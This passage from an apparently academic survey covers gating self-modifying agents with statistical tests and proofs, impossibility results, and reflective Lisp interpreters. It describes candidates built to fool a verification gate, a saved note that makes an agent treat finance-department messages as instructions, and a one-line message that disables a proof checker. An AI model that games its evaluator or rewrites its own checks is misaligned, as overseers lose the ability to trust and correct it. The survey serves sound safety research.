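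Ten attempts at a gain of 0.05 take about 113,000 pairs in all, or 227,000 individual runs. This is practical for a program that answers in milliseconds, but it takes a great deal of computing time for an agent that spends ten minutes on each task. The formula is conservative because it allows for any amount of variation in the paired results. Tests that exploit low variation, as when the two versions rarely disagree, can use fewer trials.

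### Trials of the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a problem small enough to know every right answer. A program estimates the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into strips, and a change to the program alters the number of strips. Its score is the share of the 36 areas that it gets right to within a given error. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, and compared ways of deciding whether to keep a change. With a permitted error of 0.001 in each area, the results were:

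| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with a bad acceptance | Final score | Paired trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain in eight trials | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| The same screen, then a betting test at 5% each time | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| The same screen, then a betting test with a shared budget | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None | 47.2% | 0 |

Certification prevented the quick screen's bad acceptances, all of which had lowered the score at some point in the run. But it took 8.9 times as many trials as the quick screen and raised the final score by less than two points. Testing each change at 5 per cent, without a shared budget, did just as well with slightly fewer trials. When the permitted error was tightened to 0.0001, the quick screen made no mistakes either, so certification tripled the number of trials for no benefit.

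In a second set of simulations, the shared budget did reduce errors, but it also led to fewer helpful changes being accepted. The candidates were a random mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes. When the best candidate gained only 0.10, between 3.9 and 4 per cent of runs accepted a bad change if each change faced its own 5 per cent test, compared with 0.15 per cent under the shared budget. Nearly all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes with no effect. The shared budget accepted about 0.3 helpful changes per run instead of 1.3, and the final gain was only a quarter as large. This was partly because each attempt was limited to 512 trials. At the tenth attempt, the betting test had less than a 5 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, and no test with the same error rate and number of trials could have had more than a 15 per cent chance.

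Wu and colleagues prove that the gate will almost surely accept only finitely many changes if each attempt can gather only a bounded amount of evidence and the shares of the budget have a finite sum. This holds even if the agent runs forever and always has improvements to offer. The theorem doesn't establish when the changes will stop. For 512 trials, its bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2⁵¹² × δ, which is too large to be useful for planning. An owner can also avoid this limit by allowing more trials for later attempts.

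They also used the method on a real learning program, a classifier for photographs in 100 categories. The change was a lower learning rate, their own example of an improvement that is hard to prove. After initial training, they continued from the same point with three different learning rates and chose the version that did best on development images as the candidate. The gate compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the incumbent on 954, so the gate installed the candidate. Accuracy on a further set of images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent.

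The second attempt started from the installed version. The new candidate was 0.4 points better on the development images, but in the confirmation test it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the gate kept the installed version. Each confirmation took about half a minute, compared with 70 minutes to train the three versions, so certification added little time here. Two attempts are enough to show that the procedure can work as described but too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes, and any reasonable test would have led to the same two decisions.

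In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues are also stricter about earlier results. For example, a different image classifier had gained 2.35 points on average over 25 paired training runs, and a graphic had marked the change as accepted. They no longer count it as certified because the lower bounds shown for the true gain were negative.

### Gates for language-model agents

Many self-modifying agents keep any change that raises their score on a small set of test tasks. ZayxShawn tested this rule on small language models that revised their own prompts for solving school mathematics problems. In one experiment, the prompt contained a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large, known gain. The rule accepted this improvement, but 30 to 42 per cent of the changes it accepted were no improvement when judged on 120 fresh problems. The betting test accepted only the one real improvement,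 and needed about 18 per cent fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

In another experiment, no large gain was available and the models' answers varied at random. The usual rule still accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run. These results are encouraging, but the setting was very easy because the planted improvement raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and real improvements are seldom so obvious. The guarantee also covers each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce about five false acceptances.

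In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), Sengupta, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, studied a more realistic setting by building a coding agent that could edit its own harness, with a gate based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The gate runs the old and new harnesses side by side on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the gain. It then lowers this bound to allow for the way the edit itself may shift the results, and accepts the edit unless the adjusted bound is below zero by more than a small tolerance.

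The gate was too slow for everyday use. A round that included it took about 90 minutes, while all the agent's other learning methods together took about seven, so Sengupta left it out of the main experiments on 52 real software bugs. In a separate run with the gate as the only method, it accepted no edits.

That run solved 36 of the 52 bugs, while a control run with every method switched off solved 29. Since the gate had changed nothing, Sengupta attributes the difference of seven to luck. This is a good argument for having a gate, because an agent that kept whatever scored higher would have counted it as a large improvement. The difference also casts some doubt on the paper's main result for the same model, in which a single run with all the methods but no gate solved 34 bugs. That is only five more than the control, which is less than the difference Sengupta attributes to luck.

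A sample of 52 tasks is also too small to certify ordinary gains. If an agent solved five more tasks than before and lost none, the exact test that Wu and colleagues used for photographs would give a 1 in 32 chance, or 0.031, that a candidate that was no better would do at least as well. This exceeds the first attempt's share of the budget, which is 0.025, so the gate would still reject the candidate.

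### Gains on failures and losses on successes

An agent usually revises its harness in response to tasks it has failed, and the revision may spoil tasks it used to get right. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when such a revision is safe to adopt. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent now fails, L the amount that changes on those tasks add to its overall average score, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks it now gets right. Then

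overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks and a revision changes its scores on the rest by at most 0.05 on average. Losses on those other tasks can then lower the overall score by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The revision is certain to help if L is above 0.03, which requires the average score on the failed tasks to rise by more than 0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075.

Their first rule estimates L and D from trials, sets a minimum for L and a maximum for D, and requires the guaranteed gain to stay positive after allowing for sampling error. With a very good agent, the rule can reject even a revision that solves every remaining task and spoils nothing. For example, suppose an agent fails only 5 per cent of its tasks, the maximum for D is 0.05, and the total allowance for sampling error is 0.02. The revision could then lose up to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on the successful tasks.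 With the allowance, L would have to exceed 0.0675, but only 0.05 is left to gain.

A second rule avoids this by using the losses observed in the candidate's trials instead of the largest losses allowed. It can approve improvements that the first rule can't, but confirming small gains still takes many trials. Cai and colleagues prove that, whatever the validation method, as the gap between an agent's score and a perfect score shrinks, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to one divided by the gap.

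They also tested how many good revisions a cautious gate misses. A language model produced 288 outputs, each meant to be a revised harness for solving data-science problems in Python. The gate tested the valid ones on 48 tasks and approved two. When the researchers later ran every valid revision repeatedly on other tasks, about a third appeared to meet the target for improvement. That proportion is quite uncertain, but further runs confirmed a gain of at least 0.055 for one revision that the gate had rejected. Its estimated contribution on failed tasks had been 0.146, but with only 48 tasks the lower bound was 0.038, below the target of 0.05.

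### Tolerating some bad changes

If strict gates reject so many changes, one alternative is to limit the proportion of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a gate called TRUST. Each test uses a share of a fixed budget, and each acceptance makes the next test easier. After nine accepted changes, the same share permits ten times the error rate it would have at the start, because one mistake among ten changes is a small proportion. A language model also assesses each candidate before the trials and can assign more of the budget to promising ones. Its misjudgments can't break the guarantee, because the total budget is fixed and the model commits to its allocation before seeing the results.

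In experiments with two language models on three benchmarks, 46 per cent of the changes accepted under the usual rule of keeping whatever scores higher were not improvements. With TRUST, the figure was 3 per cent, and the agents ended up with higher scores than under the stricter statistical gates.

TRUST's formal guarantee is looser than those figures, because it counts a change as bad only if the loss reaches a chosen tolerance. A long series of losses just below the tolerance would satisfy it, so bio-creep is still possible. It didn't occur in the experiments, where the largest fall in score during a run averaged 0.05 percentage points, compared with 5 points under the usual rule. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same test tasks, and the owner has to choose its size. If the correction is too small, the agent may come to fit those tasks, and the guarantee on the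 error rate no longer holds.

If an agent's mistakes are easy to reverse, accepting a small proportion of bad changes may be reasonable for the sake of faster improvement. It is less attractive if a single bad change could do lasting damage.

### What the certificate covers

A certificate of this kind is a claim that one frozen candidate scores higher on average than one frozen incumbent on a declared distribution of tasks. In the photograph experiment, the distribution was a pool of 49,968 images, so strictly the certificate doesn't extend to new photographs. The same kind of test can instead compare an agent with a fixed standard, such as solving 90 per cent of tasks, which would be closer to verifying that the agent meets a specification.

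An average can hide severe failures. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee does not limit rare disasters. Under Cai and colleagues' condition, an average change of 0.05 on the successful tasks would allow one in 20 of them to go from certain success to certain failure. The score may also be a poor measure of what people want. Moser and colleagues show that a bounded score can rise with every accepted change while the true score falls.

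The certificate no longer holds if the agent changes again. Suppose a language-model agent passes its test on Monday, and on Tuesday a user persuades it to save the note "treat messages from the finance department as instructions". The note changes the agent's harness, and the trials did not test how the agent behaves with it. To keep the guarantee, the gate would have to treat every lasting change, even a saved note, as a new candidate and run thousands of paired trials on it before the conversation could continue.

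The guarantee also lapses if the tasks change. Feng and colleagues simulated a population that shifted over time, so that the better of two versions at one moment could be the worse one later. Their careful policy finished with scores of about 0.63, while keeping the original version would have given 0.77. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that such methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and looks for policies that cope with shifts. The agent may even cause the shift, since one that becomes good at handling refunds will probably receive more refund requests. Sengupta's correction is meant for such effects, but it depends on a constant that nobody can reliably estimate while the agent is running, and nobody has proved that the gate is safe under these conditions.

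For the STROBE student, the first difficulty is getting enough trials. The broadcast lesson takes a handful of messages, and no partner will repeat a conversation 8,000 times with two versions of the student. Someone would have to simulate the partners, and the certificate would then apply only to simulated partners. Reading the student's new evaluator is easier and establishes more.

One could also test the student together with the process by which it changes. Wu and colleagues distinguish between certifying a trained model and certifying a training procedure, where each trial is a fresh run of the whole procedure. By analogy, each trial could be an entire conversation, drawn from a declared distribution and started with a fresh copy of the student. The student could rewrite its interpreter freely during the trial, and the test would measure how well it did a task at the end. This would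 be verification in advance for an agent whose interpreter changes during operation. But it would establish only how often such students succeed across conversations of that kind, so a particular student might still end a conversation unable to do anything.

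## How far the impossibility theorems reach

Proofs, limits on changes and statistical tests are ways of checking an agent before it starts work. If mathematics ruled out such checks, Jonquet and Cerri would be right no matter what engineers tried. Several theorems seem to rule them out, and most derive from one that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about properties of what a program does, rather than how it is written. "Returns the square of its input" is such a property, because two programs that always give the same outputs either both have it or both lack it, while "contains the word `define`" is a property of how a program is written. Rice proved that if some programs have a property of what they do and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it.

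The proof relies on Turing's result about halting. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for squaring. To find out whether a program a halts on an input i, they could write a new program t that does two things with any number n:

1. Run a on i and ignore the result.
2. Return n × n.

If a halts on i, then t always reaches the second step, so it squares every number. If a runs forever on i, then t never returns anything. The checker's verdict on t would therefore reveal whether a halts, for any a and i, and Turing showed that no procedure can do this. The same argument works for other properties if a program that has the property takes the place of the squaring step. (If a program that never answers already has the property, one argues about the opposite property instead.)

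The argument also covers an agent's actions. If the second step deletes the user's files, t is harmless exactly when a never halts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem from the values a program returns to its observable behaviour, including the operations it carries out.

### A candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

A gate has to compare two programs, the incumbent p and the candidate q. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete, even for a very simple true score. In their example, the true score J(p) is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

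Take any gate V that always halts, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. The proposer submits a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Compute V(p, q), the gate's verdict on q itself.
2. Output 0 if the verdict is "accept" and 1 if it is "reject".

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

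For the first step, q needs access to its own text. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s guarantees that such a program exists. Programs that print their own text are a simple example.

The proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as success rate or expected reward, provided that some program scores higher than another. If every program had the same score, a gate that rejected everything would be both sound and complete.

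Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, once p is fixed, this nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate built from the gate's own code. They regard this candidate as a formal counterpart of an agent that games its evaluator. A real proposer may not have that code, but it can learn to predict a gate's decisions from earlier verdicts or a reviewer's comments.

Anyone who knows that V is sound can prove that it rejects q, since accepting q would be a mistake, and that q is therefore an improvement. A gate other than V might approve q, but it would fail on a candidate built from its own code. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses similar programs to show that allowing a checker to abstain doesn't remove the problem. For any well-calibrated checker that always halts, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99, but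 the checker always abstains on it.

### Searching, flipping coins and keeping the gate secret

Moser and colleagues show that no gate can always find an improvement among the proposals when there is one, even if it can read the proposer's code and doesn't have to judge every candidate.

In the proof, the proposer offers a candidate q followed by endless copies of the incumbent p, which scores 0. q runs the search procedure and outputs 0 if the search selects q, or 1 if it doesn't. If the search selects q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, so the search must select something, but it can only select a copy of p.

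The impossibility also holds for gates that use randomness. Suppose a gate flips coins, halts however they fall, and has at most a one-in-three chance of error on any pair of programs. Then there are only finitely many possible sequences of flips for each pair. A deterministic program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible.

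The statistical gates of Wu and colleagues don't conflict with this result. They limit only the chance of accepting a change that isn't an improvement, may reject any number of real improvements, and score trials that finish.

Keeping the gate's code secret may stop a proposer from building q, but q still exists, so the guarantee is still false. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because they cover only procedures that a computer can carry out. This doesn't show that a person would judge the candidates better.

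### Limits on time and on the number of proposals

A sound and complete search is possible if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T. The bounded score is 1 if the program halts within T steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The search considers at most B proposals and limits the time the proposer has to produce each one. It runs the incumbent and each candidate for up to T steps, and selects the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. The search always finishes, selects only a candidate with a higher bounded score, and finds an improvement if the B proposals contain one and arrive in time. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as the search can calculate them before it begins.

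The self-referential candidate q now fails because it takes too long. To get the verdict, q has to run the search, which has to simulate q. Suppose q finished in t steps, where t is at most T. The search inside q would need at least t steps to simulate q, and q would then need more steps to produce its output, so q would take more than t steps, which is a contradiction. So q can't finish within T steps, its bounded score is 0, and the search correctly does not select it.

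The paper's accompanying Lean proof covers this result and the two theorems about gates and searches, but not the result about randomness or the following one about drift.

### Six tasks and three accepted changes

A gate that is perfect for the bounded score can still make an agent worse. Suppose there are six tasks, numbered 0 to 5. The true score is the number of tasks the agent solves, however long it takes, and the bounded score is the number it solves within T steps. The agent solves some tasks at once. On others it idles for T + 1 steps before giving the right answer, which is too late for the bounded score. Moser and colleagues' construction then gives these versions:

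| Version | Solved at once | Solved late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | None | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | None | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each change speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate detects only the gain, because the agent was already too slow on the ruined task to get credit for it. After three accepted changes, the agent solves half as many tasks as it did at the start, even though no candidate refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. A coding agent tested with a ten-minute limit could lose its ability to finish hour-long jobs in the same way.

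A longer time limit would help, but more trials with the same limit wouldn't, since the bounded scores in the table are already exact. If the limit were long enough to include the late answers, p₀ would score 6 and p₁ would score 5, so the gate would reject the first change. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for routine decisions and a longer one occasionally. They leave open how much damage a proposer could do if it adapted to the schedule.

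### Why a gate that demands proofs misses improvements

A gate can also remain sound for the true score by requiring a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does. If the proof system proves only true statements, this gate never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, but it must miss infinitely many improvements.

To see why, let q be a program that immediately outputs 1. Replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1. Suppose that for every such p, the gate would accept some proof that q is better. One could then find out whether any program p outputs 1 by running it while generating every possible proof in turn and submitting each one to the gate. Eventually, either p would output 1 or the gate would accept a proof. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it outputs 1, so the gate must miss some improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because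 if it missed only finitely many, one could list them as exceptions and the method would still work.

For example, suppose p searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and outputs 1 if it succeeds. Replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The change is very simple, but the gate can't approve it without a proof of the conjecture.

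### One method for every program, or a proof about one

All these theorems show that every general method fails on some program. That program may be different for each method, so the theorems don't rule out a proof about a particular agent. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes the same point about proofs of safety, and adds that some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given theory.

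The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge used this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which disputes an earlier argument that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. The response gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behaviour is easy to predict. It also cites an operating system that researchers have verified was correctly implemented.

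A programmer can choose to write programs that are easy to verify. The LessWrong forum post *design implement and verify* describes an odd program for adding *a* and *b*. It runs an unrelated machine for *a* steps, then returns *a* + *b* − 1 if the machine has halted and *a* + *b* otherwise. The program adds correctly for all inputs only if the machine never halts, which may be very hard to prove. But a programmer who wanted a calculator would have no reason to include the machine. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a similar approach for AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and suggest building models from operations already proved to be aligned.

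*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) disputes this, wrongly arguing that Rice's theorem still blocks a proof about one fixed program if the proof covers its outputs on all inputs. For a single program the answer is either yes or no, so a trivial procedure that always outputs "yes", or one that always outputs "no", is correct. Finding out which one is hard, but a proof can do it. For instance, Davis and Myreen's final theorem about Milawa covers every statement that one program could accept. *Limits of Uniform Certification* itself allows proofs about how long a particular sorting algorithm takes, and these also cover infinitely many inputs.

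### Testing has the same limits

Edmonds and Bryson proved that there is no general way to check programs against specifications, and recommended relying more on experiment. But a test procedure that always halts with a verdict is also a general way to check programs, so the same theorems apply to it.

For many properties, no tester can approve exactly the programs that have the property, even if it can take any finite time to approve one and never has to reject the others. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, a generalisation of Rice's, implies that such a tester can exist only if a finite number of a program's outputs is always enough to establish the property. "Returns 9 when given 3" meets this condition. "Squares every number" doesn't, because no finite number of right answers can establish it, although one wrong answer can refute it. A proof from the program's text can still establish that a particular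 program squares every number.

The theorems therefore give no reason to prefer observation to proof. Jonquet and Cerri advise looking at the solutions that emerge, which avoids these limits only because an observed solution shows no more than that the agent solved one problem once. Such a limited claim can often be checked in advance too, by running a copy of the agent on the same problem.

### The three questions about a conversational agent

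These limits are no worse for an agent whose interpreter changes, because Rice's theorem applies to it in the same way as to any other program. The STROBE student's starting code and messages determine how it evolves, so the student and all its future interpreters amount to one fixed program whose input is the conversation so far. The same is true of several agents together, since Moser and colleagues show how to combine a fixed group of interacting agents into a single program.

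The first question was whether the agent meets its specification now. For a particular student, no theorem stands in the way of an answer.

The second question was whether the agent will meet the specification after one known change. The changed agent is again a particular program, so one can try to prove something about it, as with the new evaluator E′. Moser and colleagues' theorem matters if the student has to answer this question by itself for every lesson a teacher might send. A teacher could then send code that runs the student's own gate and does the opposite of what the gate predicts. A cautious student could refuse such lessons, but it would also miss some good ones.

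The third question was about every change in the set U. Earlier examples settle the two extremes. A student that obeys every order can lose any ability, while one that is only allowed to add message types keeps its old abilities.

The question is undecidable for some sets in between. Suppose U contains whatever a particular partner will send, and the partner sends a useless evaluator only if some program it runs halts. No procedure can answer correctly for every such partner. An engineer who decides what U contains can avoid these cases.

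For conversations of limited length, an agent's exact expected score can be computed in principle. Moser and colleagues prove this for cases with finitely many possible actions and messages, a limit on the agent's computing time per turn, and known probabilities and rewards that are fractions a program can calculate. The method goes through every possible conversation. With 1,000 possible messages at each of ten turns, there are 10³⁰ conversations, which would take about 30 trillion years to check at a billion per second. In practice, one would still need to find a proof that covers many conversations together, or test a sample of them.

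### Does an agent have to stop changing to be certified?

Two other 2026 papers draw stronger conclusions from the same classical results. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

The argument represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). Let P be a safety property that a program lacks if it never returns an answer. Suppose the successor of such a program also lacks P, and at least one program that has P has a successor that lacks it. Suppose also that what the successor does depends only on what x does, not on how x is written. Then no procedure can determine, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) match, with both having P or both lacking it. This theorem is correct,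 and it is Rice's theorem applied to the property of matching one's successor.

Gumbau Mezquita then infers that even if one already knows that x has P, no procedure can determine whether Φ(x) will have it. The paper's own example refutes this. In it, P is the property of returning an answer for every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that returns an answer for at most the input 0. No successor has P, so a procedure that always outputs "no" is always right. The theorem still holds in the example, but only because no procedure can determine in general whether x has P, which the inference assumes is already known.

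The headline conclusion also omits the condition that Φ makes some safe program unsafe. The student that may only add message types can keep changing its behavior forever, yet a single proof covers how it handles the old types. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ can avoid the theorem, but says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. The sacrifice may be small, since the student could learn to respond to new message types in almost any way that doesn't change how it handles the old ones. And if a "general" system is one that may make any change, including unsafe ones, it is not surprising that nobody can certify that it will stay safe.

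The paper's result about testing is more convincing. Suppose a checker looks at a finite set of outputs at each stage and approves a system if they are all right. Then there is a sequence of systems that passes every check without ever being safe. Each system answers correctly on the inputs the checker will try and wrongly on all the others. Gumbau Mezquita applies this result to every possible checker, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many outputs. But a checker can also read the program, and a short definition can determine infinitely many outputs.

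Melo and colleagues' proposal also involves machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a useful guarantee would have to hold for every finite configuration such a machine might take on. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can list all the statements of a standard logical language that are true in every finite structure. Again, the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular statement of this kind. It is easy to prove, for instance, that every finite, non-empty list of numbers has a smallest member.

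Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a supervisor of a general AI must be a general AI too, and so would be just as hard to verify. *Provably safe systems* (2023) gives a reason to doubt this. Proofs are much easier to check than to find, so a powerful AI could supply the proof while people rely only on a simple checker and a specification they understand. Milawa's original checker approved a more powerful replacement in this way.

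The paper's closing remarks are more moderate. They leave open, as an empirical question, whether a particular system will ever become unsafe without its verifier detecting it. For some systems, a proof could also answer that question.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask what a system needs to keep improving itself without outside help. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which they call introspection, meaning the ability of a system to simulate its own operation and use the results to choose changes.

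A program can be constructed that recovers its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates what happened, and outputs a modified text, which becomes the next version. It has also been proved that a program that can make any possible edit to itself, and gets no copy of its own code from outside, must contain a description of itself and the means to interpret that description.

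This falls well short of showing that sustained improvement requires introspection. An agent can improve for a long time without being able to make every possible edit. Many agents also get their code from outside. The STROBE student's environment supplies the text of its message evaluator, and a coding agent can read its harness from a disk. Zhang and colleagues classify such systems as dependent on external support and present the threshold as a conjecture.

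Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible new version of an agent, whether it performs well enough. But the agent doesn't need to judge every possible version. It can refuse changes it can't assess, for example by accepting only those with a proof that the new version performs well enough. The theorem therefore doesn't establish, as some researchers conclude from it, that safety can't rest on the agent's own evaluation of its changes.

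Their strongest claim about safety is that no rule written into such a program can be guaranteed from within, because the program can eventually rewrite every part of itself. Their proof replaces the program's modification procedure with a different one, such as one that steps through all possible texts. But under their own definitions, the procedures a program already contains determine exactly one successor. If its modification procedure always returns the same text, the program never changes. If the procedure edits only a store of facts, and never itself or the safety rule, the rule stays in place, and one can prove this by reading the procedure. A guarantee only has to cover the changes a program actually makes, and Zhang and colleagues remark that a program's evaluator restricts these, though not the changes it could reach in principle.

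The claim is true of agents like the obedient STROBE student, whose partners choose the changes. For these agents, Zhang and colleagues are right that a rule needs enforcement from somewhere the agent can't write to. Software can provide such a boundary, although they call human and institutional oversight the only natural one at present, and therefore a structural necessity. A Simplex monitor can be placed where the controller it monitors can't modify it, and no STROBE agent can overwrite Scheme's primitive evaluator.

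## Whether the part that does the checking can also change

Suppose a STROBE student installs a new evaluator only if a valid proof comes with it, and checks the proof with a procedure called `valid-proof?`. If the student keeps this procedure in the environment that messages can modify, a teacher can order it to run

`(set! valid-proof? (lambda (proof) #t))`

From then on the student accepts anything as a proof, including an empty list. The gate covered only changes to the evaluator, so it didn't stop the order.

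The programmer could also extend the gate to cover `valid-proof?`, but the student would then have to prove something about its own proof checker, which is surprisingly hard. Alternatively, the programmer could put `valid-proof?` where no message can reach it, but then the guarantee depends on keeping it there.

Every method of verifying an agent in advance has a trusted base of this kind. Gordon's rovers rely on a fixed list of permitted changes, and a statistical gate relies on its test. The society that Jonquet and Cerri imagined has much less to rely on, because its agents learn even how to learn. Much of the disagreement between Jonquet and Cerri and their rivals is about whether anything in such an agent stays fixed, and how much can be proved from it.

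### How a program reaches its own interpreter

A program normally has no access to the interpreter that runs it. Brian Cantwell Smith gave programs this access in 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp from the early 1980s. In 3-Lisp, the interpreter is another Lisp program, which a further interpreter runs, and so on without end, in what researchers call a reflective tower. A program in the tower can run a piece of code as if that code were part of its own interpreter. The computer can create each level when a program first uses it, so it doesn't need infinitely many interpreters.

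For the first STROBE agents, Jonquet and Cerri used a simpler design by Stanley Jefferson and Daniel Friedman. Its evaluator works with an expression, an environment and a continuation, which is the rest of the pending computation, and it hands all three to a reifying procedure. The teacher's final message in the broadcast lesson relies on this:

`(learn-broadcast (set! evaluate-kqmlmsg learn-broadcast-code))`

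The student evaluates it as follows:

1. The evaluator looks up `learn-broadcast` and finds a reifying procedure with three parameters, `e`, `r` and `k`.
2. It sets `e` to a list containing the unevaluated `set!` expression, `r` to the environment of the conversation and `k` to the continuation.
3. It runs the procedure's body, `(evaluate (car e) r k)`, which calls the evaluator on the `set!` expression.
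4. The environment `r` contains the procedures that make up the evaluator, so `set!` replaces one of them.

This takes two levels of evaluation, so Jonquet and Cerri ran the whole experiment inside their own evaluator. That evaluator made the first call to `evaluate`, and the student made the second. Both ran on MIT Scheme, which no message could alter.

An endless tower lacks the foundation that Steunebrink asked for, and it is hard to describe without circularity. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman objected that reflective accounts of the tower explained it in languages that already had towers, and they set out to avoid this circularity. Any tower that actually runs ends in a language system or a processor that its programs can't rewrite.

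### Two expressions that both compute 4

A proof can start from a fixed Scheme system, but reifying procedures take away one of the most useful tools for building proofs, the ability to swap expressions that have the same value. In ordinary Scheme, `(+ 2 2)` and `(* 2 2)` both compute 4, so one can replace the other almost anywhere without changing what a program does. The exceptions are easy to spot because reserved words such as `quote` mark the places where a program uses an expression's text instead of its value. Compilers use such swaps to make programs faster. People use them in proofs, for example by proving something about a slow procedure and then substituting a fast one that gives the same results.

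Suppose the language also has a procedure, `first-symbol`, that receives its operand unevaluated and returns the first symbol in it. Then `(first-symbol (+ 2 2))` returns `+`, while `(first-symbol (* 2 2))` returns `*`, so swapping the expressions changes the result. Lisp programmers call a procedure that receives unevaluated operands a fexpr, and reifying procedures are one kind of fexpr. Since any name can refer to a fexpr, the reader can no longer spot the exceptions. Even in `(square (+ 2 2))`, the reader can't be sure the swap is safe if a message might redefine `square` as a fexpr.

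In *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial*, Wand (1998) added fexprs to the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that consists of little besides functions. Each fexpr receives a complete description of its operand's structure. Wand counted two expressions as equivalent if swapping one for the other never affects whether a program finishes with a value. He proved that, with fexprs added, two expressions are equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their local variables. If they differ anywhere else, one can write a fexpr that searches the description for the difference, then stops for one expression and runs forever for the other.

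One can still prove what a particular program does by working through it step by step. But equations between different programs, which let a proof about one apply to another, no longer hold.

This matters for the broadcast lesson, because the teacher's code reads the text of the student's evaluator and edits it. Two students' evaluators can respond identically to every message but have different code, so a lesson that inserts a new branch at a particular place in the code might work on one and break the other. Even a proof that an optimised evaluator behaves exactly like the original therefore doesn't show that the two will behave alike after the next lesson.

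Jonquet's simpler method, in which the new evaluator E′ calls the old one for every message except broadcasts, doesn't have this problem because E′ never reads the old evaluator's code. If two old evaluators behave alike, the new ones built on them will too, provided that the procedure for broadcasts doesn't read the old evaluators' code either.

John Shutt, who designed a variant of Scheme called Kernel with fexprs at its centre, replied to Wand in *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application* (2010). He accepts the theorem but attributes it to features of Wand's system that a language can do without. That system lets a fexpr take apart everything and doesn't distinguish an expression from a request for its value.

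Shutt separates a program's text from a request to evaluate it. In his calculi, the text `(+ 2 2)` differs from the text `(* 2 2)`, as it must if programs can read them. But a request to evaluate either one leads to 4, so the two requests are always interchangeable. Kernel also prevents programs from taking apart an environment or the body of a procedure, so two procedures with different code can be interchangeable. Shutt proves that whenever his calculi treat two terms as equal, no program can tell them apart.

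The drawback is that proofs are longer and have to follow the evaluation itself. In an example from Shutt's 2007 talk, adding 2 and 3 and squaring the result takes three steps in the lambda calculus and 20 in one of his calculi. Kernel's restriction also rules out some ways of teaching. A student built on Kernel couldn't follow the teacher's original lesson, which copies the body of the evaluator, though it could follow the plainer one.

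Wand concluded that useful theories would need weaker forms of reflection, and Kernel seems to be an example. Shutt notes that one could equally call Kernel a stronger language, because it contains objects that Wand's doesn't have. A designer can let messages change an agent's interpreter and still keep equations by deciding which parts of the agent other programs may read.

There is no such choice for the prompts in a language-model agent's harness. The model always receives the text itself, so two instructions that mean the same thing to a person can lead to different behaviour.

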